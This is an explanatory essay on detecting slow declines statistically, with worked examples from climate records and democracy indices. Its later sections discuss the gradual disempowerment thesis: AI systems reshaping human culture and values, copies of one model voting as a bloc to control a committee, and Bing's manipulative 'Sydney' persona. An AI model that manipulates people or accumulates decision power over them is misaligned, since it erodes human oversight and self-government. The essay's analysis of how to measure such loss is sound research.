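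Fitting a straight line to a record doesn't show whether it has a real trend. *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) shows that a straight line accounts for about 44% of the variation in a trendless random walk, however long the record is. The usual tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and a standard correction for autocorrelation removes only part of that bias.

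Even if the index is following a random walk, its 10-point fall is real, and it has no tendency to climb back. But the fall alone doesn't show that something is driving the index down or that it will keep falling. With a ratchet whose steps vary at random, an observer may know exactly how much has been lost long before anyone can show that the losses will continue.

### The detection-time formula

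*Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) calculates how many years of data it takes to detect a given trend. It counts a trend as detected when its estimated size is more than twice its standard error, which is roughly the 95% confidence level. Estimates vary by chance, so a true trend of exactly two standard errors would pass this test only half the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors.

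The standard error shrinks quickly as the record gets longer, because more readings come in and they also span more time. For yearly readings it is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{12}\,s}{n^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $a$ is its autocorrelation from one year to the next and $n$ is the number of years. Setting the yearly trend $w$ equal to 3.3 of these and solving for $n$ gives

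$$n \approx \left[11.4\,\frac{s}{w}\sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}\right]^{2/3}$$

The published formula assumes monthly data, so it has 3.3 where this one has 11.4, and its $a$ is the correlation between successive months. Putting yearly figures into the published formula gives a detection time less than half as long as it should be.

For the index with $s = 2$, the yearly formula gives these waiting times:

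| Fall per year | No autocorrelation | Autocorrelation 0.5 | Autocorrelation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 13 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 0.2 points | 24 years | 34 years | 49 years |
| 0.1 points | 37 years | 54 years | 78 years |

Slower declines take longer to detect, but the index has fallen less by the time anyone detects them. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, an index that falls by 0.5 points a year has lost about 9 points at detection, while one that falls by 0.1 points a year has lost about 5. Whether that leaves time to act depends on how hard the lost points are to recover.

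The calculation is different for a random walk, where the best estimate of the trend is the total change divided by the number of years. Its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the yearly step, so detecting the trend takes $(3.3\,s/w)^2$ years. If $s$ is 2 points and the trend is a fall of 0.5 points a year, that is about 174 years. Cohn and Lins (2005) remark in *Naturally Trendy* that people rarely argue about the size of an observed trend, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the noise. In this example, detection takes 13 years or 174, depending on those assumptions.

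### How far to trust the formula

The formula is only approximate for short series. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) compared the approximation behind it with an exact calculation. The two differed by up to 17% at an autocorrelation of 0.8, but the difference shrank as the series grew longer. The approximation was very good at autocorrelations of 0.6 or less. With only 13 readings, a threshold of two standard errors is also slightly too lenient.

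A bigger problem is that nobody knows the autocorrelation, $a$, beforehand. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, where the formula gives a wait of about 14 years. Estimating $a$ from two years of monthly data would give that wait a 95% interval of 9 to 20 years. Two years of monthly data contain 24 readings, which a yearly index would take 24 years to collect. Even then, by the same method, the 18-year wait in the table would have an interval of roughly 11 to 30 years.

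Published detection times can also differ because they define detection differently. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, derive a simpler rule for yearly data without autocorrelation, $3.6\,(s/w)^{2/3}$, which gives 9 years for the index falling by 0.5 a year instead of 13. Their rule estimates when the true trend reaches two standard errors. At that point, the measured trend would almost certainly be downward, but would have only about a 50% chance of being statistically significant. In 30 runs of one climate model, their method closely matched the dates by which 29 of the 30 showed lasting warming.

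The time needed to detect a trend varies widely between real records. For a trend of 5% a decade in ozone near the ground, Weatherhead and colleagues estimate 12 years at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 in Samoa. A less noisy series can take longer if its trend is also smaller. Ultraviolet readings are less noisy in El Paso than in Detroit, so a trend of 5% a decade could be detected in 16 years instead of 20. But the researchers expected ozone loss to cause a trend of 1.7% a decade in El Paso and 3.2% in Detroit, which would take 33 years to detect in El Paso and 26 in Detroit.

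All these estimates assume that the measurements stay comparable. If a new instrument or a reworded survey question shifts the readings by an unknown amount halfway through, the analyst has to estimate that jump as well as the trend, which lengthens the wait by a little over half, from 18 years to about 29. Ignoring the jump is worse, because in an 18-year record, a 3-point drop caused by new wording at the midpoint creates an apparent decline of 0.25 points a year.

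A sudden shift in a record can look like a slow trend. Ultraviolet readings in Albuquerque seemed to fall by 0.85% a year between 1978 and 1990, about four times the standard error. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a single sudden drop in 1986, whose cause they don't know, the trend became a rise of 0.1% a year, well within the error. When a measurement method changes, running the old and new methods side by side for a while can remove most of this problem. The overlap has to happen at the time of the change, because nobody can go back later and ask the old question.

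### Watching continuously

The trend formula describes a test that somebody carries out once. An office that repeats the test every year will eventually get a false alarm from noise alone, so continuous monitoring needs a different rule. The usual one is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories use to catch small faults in production:

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\big)$$

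Here $x(t)$ is how far the latest reading is from normal, in standard deviations, and is positive in the harmful direction. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift people want to detect. Ordinary readings average less than $k$, so $S$ keeps dropping back to zero. After a lasting shift, readings average more than $k$, and $S$ climbs until it passes the alarm level $h$.

Suppose that the aim is to catch a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, so that $k$ is 0.25. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by David Siegmund for the average number of readings before an alarm:

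$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

When nothing has changed, $\Delta$ is $-k$ and the result is the average time between false alarms. After the shift, $\Delta$ is the size of the shift minus $k$ and the result is the average detection delay. An alarm level of 4.4 gives one false alarm per 100 readings and a delay of about 15 readings, while a level of 8.6 gives one per 1,000 and a delay of about 31. Tables from the software company SAS, calculated by a different method, are consistent with these figures.

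Cutting false alarms tenfold therefore doubles the delay here, and each further tenfold cut adds about 18 readings. This is a favorable trade-off by statistical standards. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. But a delay of 31 readings, which is little more than a day for a machine checked hourly, is 31 years for a yearly index.

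A drift that keeps growing triggers the alarm sooner than a fixed shift. If the index falls by 0.5 points a year, it moves a quarter of a standard deviation further from normal each year. Ignoring noise, $S$ passes 8.6 in about nine years, while the trend test takes 13 years to reach a 90% chance of detection. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the nine years is a typical delay, but most of the time saved comes from assuming that the normal level is already known.

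This assumption is doubtful for a slow social change. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, a ten-year average typically misses the true level by about half a standard deviation. If the baseline is too high by that much, the rule raises a false alarm after about 31 readings on average. A baseline that is too low hides a real decline. The baseline must also come from before the decline began, and observers may not know when that was.

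Persistent noise also causes more false alarms than Siegmund's approximation predicts, because the approximation assumes independent readings. A rough calculation suggests that with an autocorrelation of 0.5, a rule set for one false alarm per 1,000 readings would give one in well under 100 readings. There is no equally simple formula for this case, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) uses simulation to calculate the run lengths. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes a practical alternative, in which the analyst draws blocks of consecutive readings at random from the stable part of a record and joins them into artificial series that keep much of the original autocorrelation. The analyst then adjusts the alarm level $h$ until false alarms in these series are as rare as intended. This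 makes $h$ higher, so a real trend takes longer to detect.

### Many indicators and rare declines

Someone worried about a slow decline usually watches several indicators. If they test 20 independent indicators at the 5% level and none is declining, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, so a report on whichever indicator looks worst will usually show a "significant" decline.

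The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the indicators and test each at 0.25%. An estimated trend then has to exceed about three standard errors instead of two. In the example with an 18-year wait, this adds about four years, which seems modest. Indicators that share the same noise are harder to deal with, because one bad spell can push several of them down together, and a reader might mistake their shared decline for independent confirmation of a trend.

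Most alarms can also be false when real declines are rare, as with the forecasts of political instability. Suppose 50 of 1,000 indices are declining, and a test detects 80% of the declining indices (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 90% of the stable ones (its specificity). The test would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the test caught all 50 declines, only about 34% of its alarms would be correct. Raising specificity to 99% would help much more, making about 81% of alarms correct. Checking each alarm with a second, independent test as accurate as the original would make 77% of confirmed alarms correct, but the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 real declines.

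For a one-off change in a whole society, the 5% has to come from judgement. Someone who started out thinking a decline was as likely as not should be about 89% confident after the same alarm. So two people can accept the same data and test and still disagree about whether the decline is real.

### What shortens the wait

Measuring more often helps when fluctuations are brief. If the index's readings were independent from month to month, monthly measurement would reveal a fall of 0.5 points a year in under six years instead of 13. But if the fluctuations last long enough to give an autocorrelation of 0.5 between years, and that correlation decays at a steady rate, successive months have an autocorrelation of about 0.94. The formula then gives about 18 years for either monthly or yearly measurement, because the extra readings mostly repeat the same fluctuation. *Pitfalls of Climate Network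 Construction* (2022) gives a comparable figure for estimating how closely two climate series move together, where 480 monthly values can be worth only about 50 or 25 independent ones.

Measurement errors, by contrast, are often independent from one reading to the next, so frequent readings average them out. Leroy, Anderson and Ohring (2008), in *Climate Signal Detection Times and Constraints on Climate Benchmark Accuracy Requirements*, point out that these errors add to natural variation in obscuring a trend. A study of ocean acidification, *Time-of-detection as a metric for prioritizing between climate observation quality* (2019), found that measuring often can matter as much as measuring accurately, particularly where conditions vary a lot.

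Independent replicates can help even with persistent noise. Averaging the same index over eight towns with unrelated fluctuations cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$ and halves the wait, from 18 years to about 9. Larsen, Urquhart and Paulsen (1998), in *Monitoring for Policy-Relevant Regional Trends Over Time*, note that many policy questions are about a whole region anyway, such as all its lakes, though researchers seldom discuss the power to detect regional trends. The gain shrinks quickly when the towns' fluctuations are correlated. If half the variance is common to all eight towns, the wait falls only to about 15 years, and adding more towns would never bring it below about 14.5.

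Subtracting the index of an unaffected comparison group removes fluctuations that both places share, such as those caused by weather or a recession, but adds the other place's own noise. The difference is less noisy than the original series only if the correlation between the two series is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, with the same autocorrelation as before, the time needed to detect the trend falls from 18 years to about 11. A good comparison also makes it easier to tell what caused the decline.

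But the comparison place has to be free of whatever is causing the decline, and no such place exists if the change reaches everywhere. Subtracting one declining country from another would then hide the trend completely. Climate researchers have this problem when they ask whether emission cuts are working, because they can only model the world without the cuts. *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits due to climate inertia and variability* estimates that the effect on global temperature would typically become detectable 25 to 30 years after emissions left the higher path, and that requiring 95% confidence would add several decades.

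Analysts can restore the tests' stated error rates with little effort by writing down in advance which index should fall, in what period, and how large a fall would count. If an analyst names one of the 20 indicators beforehand, its chance of a false alarm is 5%, regardless of the results for the other 19. The analyst also needs to fix the starting date in advance, because a record that begins in an unusually good year will seem to decline. In *Separating signal and noise in climate warming* (2011), the climate scientist Benjamin Santer describes judging human influence on the climate from a single noisy decade as cherry picking.

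Most people notice a decline first and form the hypothesis afterwards. They can't then test it fairly on the same data, and confirming it with new readings of the same index would take another 18 years in the example. Records from other places could provide a quicker test, if somebody has been keeping them.

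## Can a society see its own slow decline while it is happening?

Trend tests work only if a given score means the same thing every year. For something like democracy, many of the scores are people's judgements, and people's standards can change while the question stays the same. If the judges become stricter, a stable society seems to decline, and they can miss a real decline if their standards fall along with it.

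### Have democracies declined, or have the judges become stricter?

Most of the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy comes from experts. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of them to score particular features of countries they know, such as whether an election was free and fair. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, the level of democracy for the average person in the world is back to where it was in 1978. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) reports that the leading measures agree on a recent decline. But most of these measures rely at least partly on human judgement, so they could be wrong in the same way.

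In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng raised the possibility that expert ratings of democracy could fall because the experts' standards have shifted. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. If news coverage makes all the experts a little gloomier each year, the average score falls even when nothing else changes. In Little and Meng's model, the change in the average score is the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias.

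To check the trend without relying on expert judgement, they collected facts that different observers should record the same way, mostly for 1980 to about 2020.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the ruling party loses an election | Rose until about 2000, no clear pattern since |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Generally fell |
| Whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
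| Leaders trying to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators, mostly about elections and formal limits on leaders, into a simple index. Since 2000 it has generally continued to rise slowly, while the expert-based scores have fallen modestly. They acknowledge that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela, but argue that if leaders were undermining democracy on a large scale, their parties should be winning more often, which they are not.

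In a reply in the same journal, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue that elected leaders now gather power mostly by weakening courts, the press and civil society, and that counts of votes and parties barely capture this. In V-Dem's data, election indicators were the least likely to fall, while those on free expression and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often.

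Little and Meng anticipated this reply. They say that leaders who got better at subtle methods should still win more elections. However, the effect on global election results could be too small to see. Incumbents lose about a third of elections. If that rate fell from 33% to 28% between one five-year period and the next, and the world held 60 national elections a year, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. For a 90% chance of detecting a fall, the rate would have to drop to about 21%.

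Knutsen and colleagues count 32 countries in which V-Dem's index of electoral democracy clearly fell between 2012 and 2022. If incumbents in those countries became half as likely to lose, and the other 147 or so countries stayed the same, the worldwide rate of incumbent losses would fall by only about 3 percentage points. A flat worldwide rate is therefore compatible with serious damage to democracy in a few dozen countries, though not with a general collapse.

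The factual indicators have other gaps. On one seven-point scale of competition in legislatures, the five lowest categories all describe situations in which the opposition won no seats, so a democracy can deteriorate a long way without losing a point. In Little and Meng's index, 43% of country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Facts also need interpreting. In one of the election datasets, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average. The index counts term limits as democratic, but Knutsen and colleagues point out that Turkey adopted them while Erdoğan was centralising power.

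### Testing the experts

Expert scores can cover the press and the courts, but they can drift. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably couldn't correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter together, so they looked for indirect signs that this had happened.

Scores clearly declined in 32 countries, improved in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. If experts everywhere had become gloomier, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Yearly changes also haven't become more alike across countries. This is good evidence against a uniform shift in experts' judgment, but weaker evidence against a shift that mostly affects ambiguous cases, because the declines were more common in countries with middling scores.

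V-Dem's experts can revise their old scores, so Knutsen and colleagues also checked for downward revisions. They reasoned that experts who had become stricter would find their earlier scores too generous. Between the 2019 and 2023 datasets, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score, and the changes weren't consistently downward.

This test is less reassuring than it seems, because drift in experts' standards distorts the trend only when they leave their old scores alone, and nearly all of them did. Suppose an expert gave a country a 3 in 2012 and would now give the same conditions a 2. If conditions haven't changed, her record will show a false decline unless she lowers the 2012 score to 2.

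*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible. About half answered a question about global democracy before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If gloom about the world affects how experts see their own country, the first group should have rated their own countries lower. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the first group's average was 0.31, compared with 0.35 in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the true effect could be zero or a drop of almost half a step on the five-point answer scale. Answers to a question about restaurant quality, chosen because it is unrelated to democracy, were also lower in the first group, by a statistically significant 0.08.

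Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their view of the world out of judgements in their own field. The restaurant result fits that conclusion, but the two effects are too imprecise to tell apart. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak way to manipulate pessimism, since 88% of these experts already believed that global democracy had declined. And the experiment can't show whether the experts' standards changed over the previous decade.

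In the same paper, experts who were gloomier about the world had recorded somewhat larger declines in a country's liberal-democracy indicators since 2012 than other experts on the same country. Marquardt and colleagues consider the relationship small. Replacing the real mix of experts with a uniformly optimistic one would move the predicted change from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average change these experts recorded was only −0.03, so if their gloom caused the lower scores, it would be enough to explain the whole decline.

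The data don't show that the experts' view of the world biased their scores. Experts who saw their own country decline may have concluded that the world was declining too, and the scores followed their view of their own country more closely than their view of the world. Still, a bias that is small relative to the scoring scale can be as large as the disputed trend.

Other checks have similar limits. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that American experts who had coded for V-Dem, or who were outspoken on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than other experts. This makes it less likely that V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people, but the judgments of all the groups could have drifted together. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues built democracy scores from observable facts. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little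 and Meng note that the resulting trend is almost identical to their own. Weitzel and colleagues read it as confirming a decline, but that decline was well within the margin of error.

A language model might be a more consistent judge because the same model can score every year, and a bias would not distort the trend if it stayed constant. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann and Faulborn, 2025) found that where models disagreed with V-Dem's experts, one was consistently too pessimistic and another almost always too generous. A harder problem is that the models may not be independent of the experts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested newer models on 53 V-Dem indicators in 171 countries, cautions that they may partly be recalling V-Dem's published scores. A model that has learned the experts' scores would also reproduce their drift. Forecasting models trained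 on past cases of democratic decline would do the same if those scores defined the cases.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test of whether a decline is real is to have new experts score old years. Suppose a country scored 3.2 in 2012 and 2.8 in 2023. If experts recruited in 2023 also give 2012 a score of 3.2, the decline is probably real. If they give it 2.8, only the scoring standard has changed. A score of 3.0 would mean that about half of the decline was real. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked newly recruited experts to score selected dates back to 1900, which could supply some of this evidence. But knowing what happened later may affect how these experts score 2012. Having new experts score the same descriptions of invented countries every few years would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't draw on their local knowledge.

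More facts about the press and the courts would also help. Little and Meng suggest, for example, asking experts what percentage of the media the state owns. Another test is to wait for more elections. If the expert scores are right, incumbents in the countries with the largest declines should eventually lose less often than incumbents in similar countries whose scores held steady. A bias that all coders share wouldn't produce that difference.

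For now, the evidence for serious decline in particular countries is stronger than the evidence for a large decline worldwide. V-Dem's comparison with 1978 weights countries by population, so it depends heavily on the largest ones. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit's index stopped falling in 2025, when almost three-quarters of 167 countries improved or stayed the same. By contrast, V-Dem's release statement for its 2026 data describes the latest one-year falls in the United States as by far the largest since 1789. A gradual shift in how coders worldwide rate countries can't easily explain a sudden fall in one country, though American experts could have their own bias.

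### When the public's standard falls too

If experts have become stricter, they are raising false alarms. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the opposite danger in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and that lower level becomes the new normal. One of his anecdotes is about a colleague's grandfather, a Danish fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed to find bluefin tuna in his mackerel nets because he couldn't sell the tuna.

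If a stock shrinks by 2% a year, three scientists with successive 30-year careers will each report a loss of 45%, but over the three careers the stock will have fallen by 84%. This can happen even if nobody forgets anything, as long as each scientist measures the loss from the stock they first saw. In his essay, Pauly illustrates his argument with examples but doesn't measure how common this mistake is.

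People's sense of what is normal can also shift within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) matched more than 2 billion Twitter posts to weekly temperatures in counties across the continental United States. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather came mostly from the weather two to eight years earlier.

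A baseline that follows so closely can hide a decline of any size. If an index falls by 0.2 points a year, it always seems about 1 point below normal to someone who compares it with its level about five years ago, whether it has been falling for ten years or fifty. If ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, that person may never notice the decline. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' climate projections, temperatures rise a great deal by 2100 but stay close to what people would by then consider normal.

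Unusual temperatures still made people's posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the weather. A survey that asks how people feel might therefore pick up a decline that one asking whether anything seems unusual would miss. The study is limited because Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and people may remember a cooler past without thinking it worth a post. Its projection to 2100 also assumes that the baseline will keep moving at the same speed.

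If people judge gradual change poorly, presenting it differently might help. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed people either a chart of a town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake froze each winter. Both reflected the same warming. In experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). A randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect was replicated with 249 people. Follow-up experiments with 398 more suggested that it occurs because people see a sudden shift in the yes-or-no record even when the underlying change is gradual.

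This method has drawbacks as a way of monitoring a society. A yes-or-no record discards information. With normally distributed noise, it is at best about 64% as informative as the original readings, so a trend that takes 13 years to detect in the readings would take at least 15 in the record. The record also gives a false impression of a sudden shift, as Liu and colleagues recognise, and in politics this could lead people to expect a tipping point that doesn't exist.

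Everyone can agree on whether a lake has frozen or a defeated president has left office, but few political events are that clear. To classify courts as independent or not, someone has to choose a cutoff, which partisans can manipulate. Participants in the experiments also saw the whole record at once and rated it immediately, while people living through a slow decline have to find the record first. The experiments don't show whether the extra concern lasts or changes what anyone does.

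### When the change alters what people want

A fisherman who has never seen a large tuna can read old catch records and agree that something has been lost. Decline is harder to recognize when people's values have changed too, because they can read the records and not mind the loss.

Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) builds on the gradual disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues to argue that AI could change culture in this way. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but they may not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes what they want. AI systems may come to produce much of what people read and watch, choose what reaches them, and replace some of the friends and mentors they would have argued about it with. People's preferences could then shift without anyone feeling a loss. Boycotts, elections and public consultations wouldn't help,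 because they depend on people objecting.

In a second paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Sahoo adds that each step would seem a reasonable response to circumstances, so people would see the overall loss only once it was irreversible. The paper gives a period of 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures come from a simulation, so they reflect its assumptions and are not evidence of how fast a real society would change.

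It is hard to dispute that culture affects how people judge culture. But Sahoo's strongest claim, that people can't recognise the change, doesn't fit the examples in *Memetic Capture*. One is social media, whose algorithms Sahoo blames for radicalising politics and eroding trust. People have argued about its effects for years. Another is "Sydney", the manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Newspapers were writing about it within weeks.

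People also don't all change at once. Parents object to what their children watch, some religious communities refuse new technology, and emigrants who come home notice what has changed. For a cultural shift to go unnoticed, it would have to affect nearly everyone at about the same speed. A weaker version of the argument still holds. The people who remember the old ways may notice the change and object, but others can dismiss them as nostalgic, and eventually they die. The change would be visible throughout, but fewer and fewer people would want to reverse it.

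Outsiders and old records can help reveal a slow decline even when most people feel no loss. Researchers can compare communities that adopt a technology early with those that adopt it late, or repeat a survey question from decades ago. Sahoo implicitly accepts this by proposing an index of human influence over culture, which would be pointless if nobody could detect the change. Comparisons between communities are imperfect because late adopters usually differ from early ones in other ways.

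Detecting a change in values doesn't show that the change is a loss. Most people today would think worse of their country if women couldn't vote, but many people in 1800 would have seen women's suffrage as a decline. When a society and its values change together, people usually prefer the version of society that fits their own values. This happens after both moral progress and successful manipulation, so older people's complaints and younger people's contentment can't show which has taken place.

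How people came to hold the new values is better evidence than their approval alone, since people can approve even of AI conversations that may weaken their own judgement. It matters whether they heard serious arguments against the new values, whether they could have refused the change, and whether they still endorse their values after learning where those values came from. But dismissing their approval altogether would make the theory impossible to test, because contentment would count as proof of capture and protest as proof that capture had begun.

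An experiment could help separate a shifted baseline from a change in values. Researchers could ask people how satisfied they are with, for example, how much control they have over their community's affairs, after showing half of them a reliable record of how much people had thirty years earlier. If those who see the record are less satisfied than those who don't, they still care about what was lost and hadn't known how much of it there was. If there is no difference, they may have come to want something else, or they may never have cared. Answers to the same question from thirty years ago, if they exist, would help distinguish these two explanations.

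## What could be measured to show humans losing influence?

Researchers can show how much control people had thirty years ago only if somebody measured it at the time. For influence that might pass to AI systems, the baseline is roughly the present, so what people record now will limit what anyone can prove later. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment thesis, list candidate measures for the economy, culture and politics.

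### National indicators

| Indicator | Record from before AI | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Over a century in the US | It can fall for other reasons |
| AI's share of GDP | None | Nobody agrees how to divide the credit |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | None | "Mainly" is a matter of judgement |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Nearly all of it | Many works are now mixed |
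| Relationships between people and AI systems | None | They may add to human friendships or replace them |
| Complexity of laws | Old statutes survive | AI can also explain laws to people |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | None | An adviser can be hard to tell from a decision-maker |

Labour's share of GDP is the only one of these measures with a long numerical record. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall should eventually stand out. In an invented example, the share varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and an autocorrelation of 0.8. If it started to fall by half a point a year, reliable detection would take about 17 years under the trend formula, and labour would have lost about 8 points by then.

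A fall in labour's share of income is harder to interpret. If the economy grew tenfold while the share dropped from 60% to 12%, workers would earn twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide it. If people also owned the machines and lived on the profits, they would lose bargaining power as workers but might keep their influence as owners. The share could also stay high while influence fell, if companies kept paying people to approve decisions that software had already made.

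Consumer spending, about 70% of US GDP, could help in interpreting a fall in labour's share of income. If spending held up, people would still steer production through what they buy, but they would depend on investments or the state for the money.

AI's share of GDP is a less direct measure than it sounds, because someone has to decide how much AI produced. For example, a lawyer who used to spend eight hours on a contract might now spend two with AI and still charge £800. A statistician could reasonably credit AI with three-quarters of the work, based on the hours saved, or with 0.25% of the price, if the software cost £2.

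The political indicators are just as ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. But a citizen with a good AI assistant may understand a complicated law better than citizens once understood a simple one. Whether the assistant helps her depends on whether she could find out when it was wrong.

These ambiguities stem from a lack of external reference points, which Kulveit and colleagues concede. A lake manager can compare a murky lake with a clear one nearby. Judging whether a culture serves people worse than it used to requires a standard for what people want, but the culture helps shape those wants. Partly for this reason, most of the proposed indicators measure how much AI a society uses rather than what its people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that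 displaces their influence is an unsolved research question.

Mathematical definitions of power don't yet supply the missing standard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) evaluates several of them against four requirements. A measure should not depend on a guess about people's goals, should count steering and not luck, should have meaningful values at zero and one, and should support an index of loss. POWER, a measure from 2021, is the value a person could expect to achieve, averaged over many possible goals. The average depends on how likely the analyst thinks each goal is. POWER also gives a high score to someone whom a machine rewards generously whatever they do, although that person steers nothing.

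Another measure, called empowerment, roughly reflects how many different outcomes a person's actions can bring about. It leaves out whether the person can get what they want. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates a similar problem with an unlabeled remote control for the universe. Whoever holds it could cause almost anything, but isn't very powerful without knowing what each button does.

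A more cautious approach is to rank one situation above another only when it is clearly better for the person in every respect. This avoids guessing at goals but leaves many pairs of situations unranked. For example, it wouldn't show whether someone with less say at work but more say in local politics has lost influence overall.

### Who can win a vote

Formal decisions are easier to analyse because the rules state who can decide what. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and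 who belongs to them.

One framework describes three ways people could lose power. In *disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that can determine outcomes. In *agenda control*, AI systems have no vote but shape which options reach the people who vote.

A committee of seven that decides by majority shows how the metrics work. Any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 35 such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI members replace people one at a time.

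| AI members | AI share of seats | Minimal coalitions with no AI | Minimal coalitions with no human | How often a united AI bloc gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35 | 0 | n/a |
| 1 | 14% | 15 | 0 | 66% |
| 2 | 29% | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| 3 | 43% | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

On a seven-member committee that decides by majority vote, three AI members can't win without at least one human. Once a fourth AI member replaces a human, the AI members can win on their own, and the humans can't win without an AI member. This replacement raises the AI share of seats from 43% to 57%, the same increase as every earlier replacement, so someone tracking the share would see nothing unusual.

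Two of the three metrics can also fail to show the change. The minimal coalitions always have four members, and their average make-up follows the share of seats. With four AI members, 34 of the 35 coalitions still include a human. An observer sees the change only by looking at the coalitions one by one. The number of all-human coalitions is a more useful warning, because it falls from 35 to 15 with the first AI member and to 1 with the third.

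How much the fourth AI seat matters depends on whether the AI members agree. AI members that often disagree will still need human votes, but copies of one model may vote as a bloc. The last column of the table assumes that the AI members vote as a bloc and that each human is equally likely to vote either way. Three AI members would then get their way 94% of the time, so people would have lost most of their ability to overrule the bloc before AI members held a majority.

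Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and suggest monitoring how far a body is from it. This state reflects concentrated power, whether humans or AIs hold it. A committee controlled by one human chair would be in this state. A committee of seven AI members that decides by majority would not, because any four members could decide, which gives 35 minimal coalitions. The exception would be if the analyst counted copies of one model as a single member. Anyone who uses distance from this state as an indicator of human influence therefore also has to check who is in the coalitions.

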